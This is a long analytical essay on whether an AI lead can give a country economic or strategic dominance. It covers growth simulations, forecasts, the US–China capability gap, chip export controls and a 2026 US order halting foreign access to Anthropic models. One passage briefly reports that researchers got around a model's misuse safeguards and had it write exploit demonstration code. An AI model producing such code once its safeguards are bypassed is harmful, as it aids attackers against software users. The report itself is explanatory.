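Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. If λ is negative, the follower catches up through copying, investment or market saturation, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other parameters link the gaps. The leader learns from the AI it has running (β), deploys more AI when its technology is better (ρ), and spends part of its extra income on hardware (μ). A hardware shortage limits deployment (τ).

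Whether the gaps close depends on whether catching up is stronger than these links. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, they close if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ is negative and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is greater than βμ. (Deployment must also not run away by itself, which it cannot do while λ₂ is negative.)

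Two of Sytsma's cases illustrate these conditions. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and followers catch up. In the "development flywheel", followers also copy quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from using its AI.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ (each) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: λ₁λ₂ against βρ | 0.0625 > 0.005 | 0.04 < 0.81 |
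| Scarce hardware: λ₁(λ₃ + μ) against βμ | 0.06 > 0.0005 | 0.02 < 0.09 |
| Result | Gaps close | Gaps widen |

The sums are negative in both cases, so the outcome depends on the products. In the flywheel case, each gap would halve in about three and a half years without links to the others. With the links, the logarithmic gaps eventually double about every year while hardware is plentiful, and every four and a half years once it runs short. The follower still falls further behind during a hardware shortage, though more slowly, because the leader can afford to build more hardware.

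In a third case, the "stable gap", plentiful hardware would widen the gaps, while scarce hardware would let them close, but so slowly that about half of the lead would remain after 30 years. For a decade or more, a follower in that position might find it hard to tell whether it was catching up.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly, with 500 runs for each combination. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

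| Head start and investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but less than 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The 100-fold results for head starts of 6 and 12 months fall in between. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps closed, but it made very large gaps more common. Sytsma also counts the runs in the middle column as decisive economic advantages, although the leader in them was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

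Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader kept spending its extra income on hardware, and in two it pulled away mainly by learning from deployment. Learning from deployment is rarely the main cause partly because a leader that deploys more and more AI usually runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main source of its advantage. The gap took about ten years on average to appear with an intelligence explosion, and longer by the other routes.

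Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slowed the leader's research and made it harder for the leader to get hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limited how widely the leader could deploy its AI, for instance by keeping that AI out of other countries' markets. The figures show how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

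| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial: medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial: strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment: weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment: medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment: strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If AI is improving itself, a fivefold gap is therefore late for the follower to begin denial. In these runs, strong denial that began much earlier prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps, and its success rate fell quickly as the follower waited. When denial began at the fivefold gap and failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

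Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's response may matter more than its strength. The runs with an intelligence explosion support this better than the others. In the runs without one, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of denial made an enormous difference at a fivefold gap. Those percentages rest on only about 80 runs. Sytsma also represents each response by changing the model's parameters and doesn't consider how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would cut the leader off from chips.

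### How much the assumptions decide

These results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they should not be read as a 40 to 60 per cent chance of economic dominance. He drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 per cent of the runs. Given his other ranges, any positive λ₁ makes the gaps widen, so those runs were bound to diverge. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap.

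The upper limit of 0.50 is mostly a judgement. Sytsma started from an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, or logarithmic growth of about 1.4 a year. He supposed that automated research would quadruple this pace, adding three times the original rate. He assumed that half of the progress would matter for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.53, which he rounded down. He cites evidence for the assumption of a half but not for the quarter. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41 per cent of the draws would be positive.

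He used the whole range from 0 to 1 for both the strength of learning from deployment (β) and the effect of better technology on deployment (ρ), because no past technology serves as a guide. The range for hardware bottlenecks is similarly speculative.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. Sytsma found that a decisive economic advantage remains possible even if some tasks still need people. But as long as people do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output and the feedback through deployment weakens. This would happen in a bloc that had automated all its office work but still needed human builders.

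Sytsma also simplifies by keeping the parameters constant, though copying might get easier as the follower has more to copy. He notes that if catching up grew stronger as the gap widened, the lead would become very large but finite instead of growing forever. He leaves out alliances and ordinary trade in goods, and he assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI.

The model is much better for showing what could happen than for estimating how often it would. Under his equations, a leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion, even while its rivals copied it quickly. This corrects the idea that only self-improving AI could bring lasting economic dominance, though the runs suggest that, without self-improving AI, an extreme gap would arise only under a narrow range of conditions.

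### What economists expect

Few economists expect growth near the rates these scenarios require. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above official projections. Even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050.

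The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, and their 80 per cent range for growth under it ran from 1 to 7 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, cites slow adoption, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres as reasons for their caution. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed in February 2026. That may change the forecasts less than one would think, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

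Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. This would already be remarkable, since growth of 4.7 per cent doubles an economy in 15 years. Double-digit growth, they argue, needs five things at once:

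1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can make, instead of turning to those it cannot.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, since growth of 14 per cent would still count as a win.

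Much of this caution comes from the idea of weak links. Suppose a job has two stages that take five hours each, and AI makes the first one instant. The job still takes five hours, so output can at most double. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links leave output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

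But the last bottlenecks may also disappear. If AI took over 99 per cent of the time in that job, output could rise a hundredfold. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth passes 30 per cent a year once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks, though Epoch AI itself thinks the model reaches that point implausibly fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

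Much of the disagreement comes from what economists put into their models. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel to estimate AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu arrived at about 0.07 percentage points a year, while Aghion and Bunel got between 0.5 and 1.3. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts Acemoglu's estimate for total output into extra growth of about 0.12 per cent a year, and compares this with Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30 per cent or more.

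*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers most of this range with three scenarios for the United States. By 2030, output is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Automated research contributes little in any of the scenarios, because physical tasks still hold research back. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a growth explosion. Sytsma built one into most of his runs, so neither model can be used to estimate how likely a growth explosion is.

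*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found a boom in data centre investment but little sign so far of an effect on overall productivity. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that probably predate the spread of generative AI. The staff did most of their analysis in June 2026, and at this early stage slow adoption would look much the same as a late acceleration.

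These forecasts imply very different shifts in power between countries. If a leader's economy grew at 3.5 per cent a year and its rival's at 2.5, the leader would gain 21 per cent relative to its rival over 20 years. If the leader somehow sustained 15 per cent while its rival stayed at 2, its relative size would increase elevenfold over the same 20 years. That would transform what each side could spend on its armed forces, but it is still far short of the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations.

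Both calculations also assume that the rival gets much less out of AI, and many economists doubt this. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* ("The winners from AI growth may not be only China and the US"; 冷眸, 2026) reports on a survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe, which the Financial Times published in October 2026. Of these economists, 54 per cent expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Companies can cut their costs by buying AI tools, even in a country that has no frontier models of its own.

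## Why a technical lead may fade or go unused

A country that leads in AI could fail to dominate for two reasons. Its rivals may copy the technology and shrink its lead. Or the lead may last, but the country may use its AI poorly while a rival puts slightly worse AI to work in many more factories, offices and army units.

### How followers copy

The easiest way to copy a leader is to read what it publishes. Even a demonstration without an explanation helps, because rivals learn that the approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and an account of the training method.

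A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This saves a lot of work, though a model that only imitates is unlikely to overtake the original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but the committee is not neutral, because it wants to punish such extraction. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts also credit Chinese developers with being more efficient.

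The computing power needed to match an old result keeps falling. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used 22 months earlier for GPT-4. R1 still scored higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, at 139 against GPT-4's 126. A follower can reach the leader's old position with much less computing power than the leader used, although catching up with the leader's newest model takes far more.

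A follower that stole a model's weights would have a complete copy at once. It would still need chips to run the model for millions of users, and it would need researchers to build the next one. Any company can study the best open-weight model and build on it without theft.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that this kind of copying will keep any decisive strategic advantage from lasting, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. But Aschenbrenner thought an even shorter lead would be decisive, so the example is less reassuring than it sounds.

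### How far behind China is

Epoch AI measures the American lead in months by taking the best Chinese model's score and checking how long ago an American model first reached it. The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

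In 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept the questions for two of them private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which erased the American lead on some tasks but not all, despite the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model tops a ranking in which people compare models' work on the visible parts of websites, but gets only about 39 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. British and American government testers found it well below the newest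 frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

Other measurements use percentages, which can make the same gap look trivial. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. That figure is compatible with a lag of several months, since scores at the frontier may rise by only a few per cent in that time. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) put the gap at 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own test results were about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

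The gap has grown since the summer. In late October Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, introduced a harder version of its index that gives more weight to long tasks a model must complete by itself. Over the next month or so, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("All Chinese models drop out of the top 10: has the US–China AI gap widened again?"), which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. It was 4 points in January, but on an older version of the index, so part of the increase since January comes from the change of test.

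Points on this index do not convert precisely into months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Most of these measurements fit a lag of four to nine months. The lag is probably close to nine months for long, difficult tasks and shorter for everyday ones.

A six-month lag also means more than it used to. thezvi wrote in July that the lag had shortened in months, but that "the months are denser now" because more progress happens in each.

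### What could widen the gap

AI-driven research is the most worrying possibility for a follower. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. At OpenAI, AI agents' daily work for the average researcher rose from the equivalent of half a working day in May to 5.7 working days in October. If only the leader has AI good enough to do this work, its lead could become self-reinforcing, as in Sytsma's growth model.

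But research output has not yet grown as fast as AI labour. In the autumn, OpenAI's researchers were running only 1.68 times as many experiments per person as in 2025, although their agents' working time had grown more than elevenfold since May. Something other than labour must be limiting them, most likely compute, because every experiment needs chips.

Scarce compute holds Chinese developers back much more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage on hard tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis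 index at $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

Secrecy could widen the gap too. American companies are already making their models harder to distil. They could also keep their best models for their own researchers, which would leave rivals with nothing to imitate. Public rankings would then understate the gap. But a company that stopped selling its best model would lose revenue it needs to buy chips, and a government or patient investors would have to replace it.

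### Ding's theory: the winner is the best adopter

The leader may keep its rivals several months behind, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this may matter less than who uses the technology most widely. He writes about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and lead to further inventions in each. Electricity is the standard example.

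Ding argues that the large gains from a new technology come decades after its invention, once thousands of ordinary firms have changed how they work. Those changes take many competent engineers, so he gives more weight to broad technical training than to a few brilliant laboratories. An older, competing theory holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and profiting from being first. Ding tests both theories on three industrial revolutions.

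1. **Britain, from about 1780 to 1840.** The older theory credits Britain's dominance of new industries such as cotton textiles. Ding credits the spread of machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.
2. **The United States, from about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led in the new chemical industry, yet it was the United States that became the leading economy. American firms used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and much else, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers.
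3. **Japan and the United States in the late twentieth century.** By the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It never did. Ding's explanation is that American firms adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained far more people in computer science.

The Japanese case is especially useful because the older theory predicted a change of leader that did not happen. However, Japanese share and property prices collapsed after 1990, which would have slowed the economy however well the country had used computers. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a technology's spread from everything else that makes a country grow.

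The theory does not imply that China will win. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy, and that people who judge it by its patents and top laboratories therefore overrate its prospects.

### Horowitz's theory: money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, cited earlier on automated nuclear forces, proposed a military counterpart in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich states and slow the spread. A need for deep reorganisation can favour newcomers, because successful armed forces have careers, habits and prestige built around the old way of fighting.

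Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major organizational change. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered them at the end of the First World War, but it treated them mainly as support for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a drastic change in how a group recruits and operates. Horowitz found that newer militant groups adopted it more readily than established ones such as the Provisional IRA.

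AI doesn't fit neatly into Horowitz's theory because training a frontier model costs so much that it favours the richest countries, while many armies can afford to run a copy of an open-weight model. In his 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz expected advantages to be short-lived if military AI came mostly from commercial technology, and longer-lasting if armed forces had to develop it for themselves. Either way, officers would have to give up some decisions and rewrite their plans around machines, and an army that refused could fight much as before even if it had the best model in the world.

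### If AI can do the adopting itself

Ding and Horowitz drew their evidence from technologies that people had to learn to use. In the early twentieth century many factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which took decades. Advanced AI might involve much less delay because it could do the rearranging itself.

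In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected companies to struggle with early AI tools because each one has to be fitted into existing work. But an AI "drop-in remote worker" could join a company much as a new employee does, reading its documents and using its software. Such a system could also supply the engineers Ding thinks countries lack, and new companies could use it from the start and drive slower ones out of business. If this happens, the first three industrial revolutions may be poor guides to a fourth one driven by AI.

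Some human obstacles would remain, as Fearon argued about new weapons. A hospital's lawyers have to accept the risk of letting a machine treat patients, and an admiral has to agree that his ships are obsolete. But a government in a hurry might overrule them, as governments have done in wartime, so these obstacles are more likely to delay the change than prevent it.

Easy adoption would help followers as well as the leader. If a Chinese model six months behind the frontier could install itself in Chinese factories, the leader would get the benefits only six months before its rival. Easy adoption therefore does not produce dominance unless rivals also fail to copy the technology. The claim that a technical lead brings dominance is much stronger if AI improves so fast that six months is enough to transform an economy or an army.

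### Who is using AI

There is no single reliable comparison of AI adoption in the United States and China. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans and about 16 per cent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The American rate ranked 24th in the world. But CNNIC, China's official internet registry, counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft has less data on China, where people mostly use Chinese services, and CNNIC's count includes people who may have used AI only occasionally.

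Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. In autumn 2025 about 10 per cent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, the share rose to roughly 17 per cent. Both figures are about a year old, and neither distinguishes firms that had reorganised their work around AI from those that merely let a few employees use a chatbot.

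China has a clear lead in factory automation. In 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots and American factories about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those robots repeat fixed movements, so the figures are a poor measure of AI use. But they show that China will have more machines, and more people used to running them, when better software arrives.

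This fits JPMorganChase's description of the two countries' strategies, in which the United States concentrates on the most advanced models and hardware, and China increasingly on using AI at scale. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, Patterson and Mallaby doubt that American success is inevitable. The two strategies may overlap more than they appear to, since many American companies use Chinese open-weight models.

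### A race without a single winner

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl divides the AI competition into the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies the world uses, and the integration of AI into physical things such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which the United States keeps its lead in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper technology abroad and puts AI into machines and factories.

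Kahl published the article in January, when the best Chinese models were close behind. He thought the difference was already marginal for tasks such as summarising documents or writing routine code. The wider gap in December weakens his argument only a little, because those tasks do not need the newest model. His assumption that the fields will stay separate is a bigger problem. If a frontier model could design better robots and chips, and plan the factories to make them, a lead in models could become a lead in the other fields too.

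In *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), also in Foreign Affairs, Jim Mitre of RAND examines the difficulty the United States has in turning technical breakthroughs into a real lead over its rivals. He and Kahl had earlier described five races with China instead of one, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Two of these races are over adoption, by national security organisations and by the wider economy, and a country can lose both while its laboratories stay ahead.

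CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* similarly argues that a government that wants to benefit from winning the race needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI will lead to something it values, such as profit or success in war. Without one, it may build impressive AI and gain little from it. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, says the United States should build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. He warns that China might otherwise do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

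### What foreign policy experts expect

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 experts in foreign policy, security, law and related fields. The experts used a scale from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035. Concentration meant that only two or three actors could build it, and diffusion meant that dozens of states and other groups could.

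The experts split almost evenly, with 46 per cent expecting concentration and 54 per cent diffusion. Only 10 per cent gave an answer between 40 and 60, so the average would describe a future that hardly anyone predicted. The Council suggests that the experts may disagree about whether more computing power will keep producing better models, or may mean different things by diffusion. The second explanation is plausible because in 2035 dozens of countries might be able to build a model far better than today's best and still be years behind the leaders.

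The survey defined concentration as two or three actors at the frontier, which is not the same as one country ruling the rest. It asked about concentration in the ability to build frontier AI, so a respondent could expect that and still agree with Ding that the countries using AI best will gain the most.

The experts thought some events could change how widely the capability spreads. More than 65 per cent said that a major open release of a frontier model would spread it, and more than 60 per cent said that a government takeover of a frontier AI company would concentrate it. Fifty-three per cent said that a conflict between the United States and China would also concentrate it. Forty-three per cent said the same of a binding international treaty, perhaps because they pictured agreements like those that limit how many states have nuclear weapons.

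## Power over countries that depend on foreign AI

A country that cannot build frontier AI can still use it, as long as someone abroad keeps selling it chips or access to models. The seller's government may then gain power over that country without defeating it in war or outgrowing it.

Dependence gives a supplier leverage when the supplier controls a step that others need, the substitutes are poor, and a cut-off would cost the supplier less than the buyer. Suppose that losing access to a model would cost a country $10 billion. If the supplier's government demands a concession worth $6 billion, the country has reason to give in. If an open-weight model could make up most of the loss, so that a cut-off cost only $4 billion, the country would have reason to refuse. The country may also not believe the threat if a cut-off would cost the supplier $8 billion in sales.

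### Who controls each step

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The AI supply chain has several, in different countries.

| Step | Who controls it | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent |
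| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | More than half |
| Data centres | United States | 72 per cent of AI compute added since 2022, against China's 10 |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (United States) | Every frontier model since 2023 is American |
| Refining rare earths, metals used in chip-making equipment | China | About 90 per cent |

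The United States has more control than the table shows. ASML's machines contain American parts, and US export law also covers many foreign-made chips if their makers used American tools or software. Washington can therefore forbid a factory in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese customer. ASML has never delivered one of its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019 under American pressure.

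China has used its own chokepoint, rare earths, in return. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on them, then suspended the controls for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month. The United States suspended some of its trade restrictions as part of the same truce.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run data centres but gives it little power over other countries, since most generate their own. An electricity shortage can still stop a country that has the other inputs AI needs. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a model in which a country with plenty of chips grows quickly until it runs short of power or of water for cooling. An adversary can also attack any of these inputs, and the paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centres.

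### American chip controls

In October 2022 the US government banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The ban covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government banned the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

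In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing speed, and *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* places it in the generation just before Nvidia's best chips. A formal rule in January required officials to judge each application separately instead of presuming refusal, and outside testers in the United States to check the chips before shipment. Sellers also had to certify that American customers had enough chips, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026).

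China then froze purchases of the chips and later limited them to special cases, although Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). At the end of January, Beijing approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026). By mid-May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia still hadn't shipped them any chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Both governments' rules contributed to the delay.

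### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that American export controls have held back Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. The planned H200 orders also suggest that the controls have had an effect. Alibaba and ByteDance could already buy Chinese chips from Huawei and others, so they would hardly have wanted hundreds of thousands of older American ones unless the Chinese chips were worse or too scarce.

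China's small share of the world's AI compute is weaker evidence of the effect of export controls. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so some of the gap would exist without the controls.

DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to get around the first ban. People who think the controls failed often cite R1, which shows that a capable team could do a great deal with chips the early rules allowed. It is weak evidence of how that team would have done under strict rules from the start.

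The evidence that controls spurred China's chip industry is also strong, although they did not create the industry. China set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the American ban. The ban changed the behaviour of Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips but now had a reason to help Huawei improve its own. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone containing an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without ASML's best machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

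Beijing showed its priorities most clearly in its handling of Nvidia's H200. It kept the chip from Chinese AI companies so that they would keep ordering Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better. But Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* that the government planned to let the biggest companies buy a small number because soaring demand had caused a shortage.

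The controls can therefore slow China now but make it harder to slow later. Which effect matters more depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform an economy or an army. If that happens within two or three years, China's chip industry will probably not have caught up, and the controls will have achieved much of what their supporters wanted. If it takes fifteen years, the United States may have given up its leverage over China's chip supply in exchange for a temporary lead.

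### Eighteen days in June

Chip controls limit what a country can build. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could also stop foreigners, including people in allied countries, from using a finished model.

Early that month Anthropic announced that it would give governments and institutions in about fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model, through Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme. On 9 June it released two new versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

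At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

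Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate, narrower cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

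Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the order kept allied governments from using a model while leaving the ability that had caused the alarm available to anyone.

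#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese firms. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreigners. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

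A harder problem is whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release would be a considerable stretch, especially since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

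The government's best reply is that foreigners could use the answers for distillation. The essay compares this to reverse engineering. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though engineers can, with great effort, work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation is arguably more practical than reverse engineering, so the analogy weakens the government's case but doesn't settle it.

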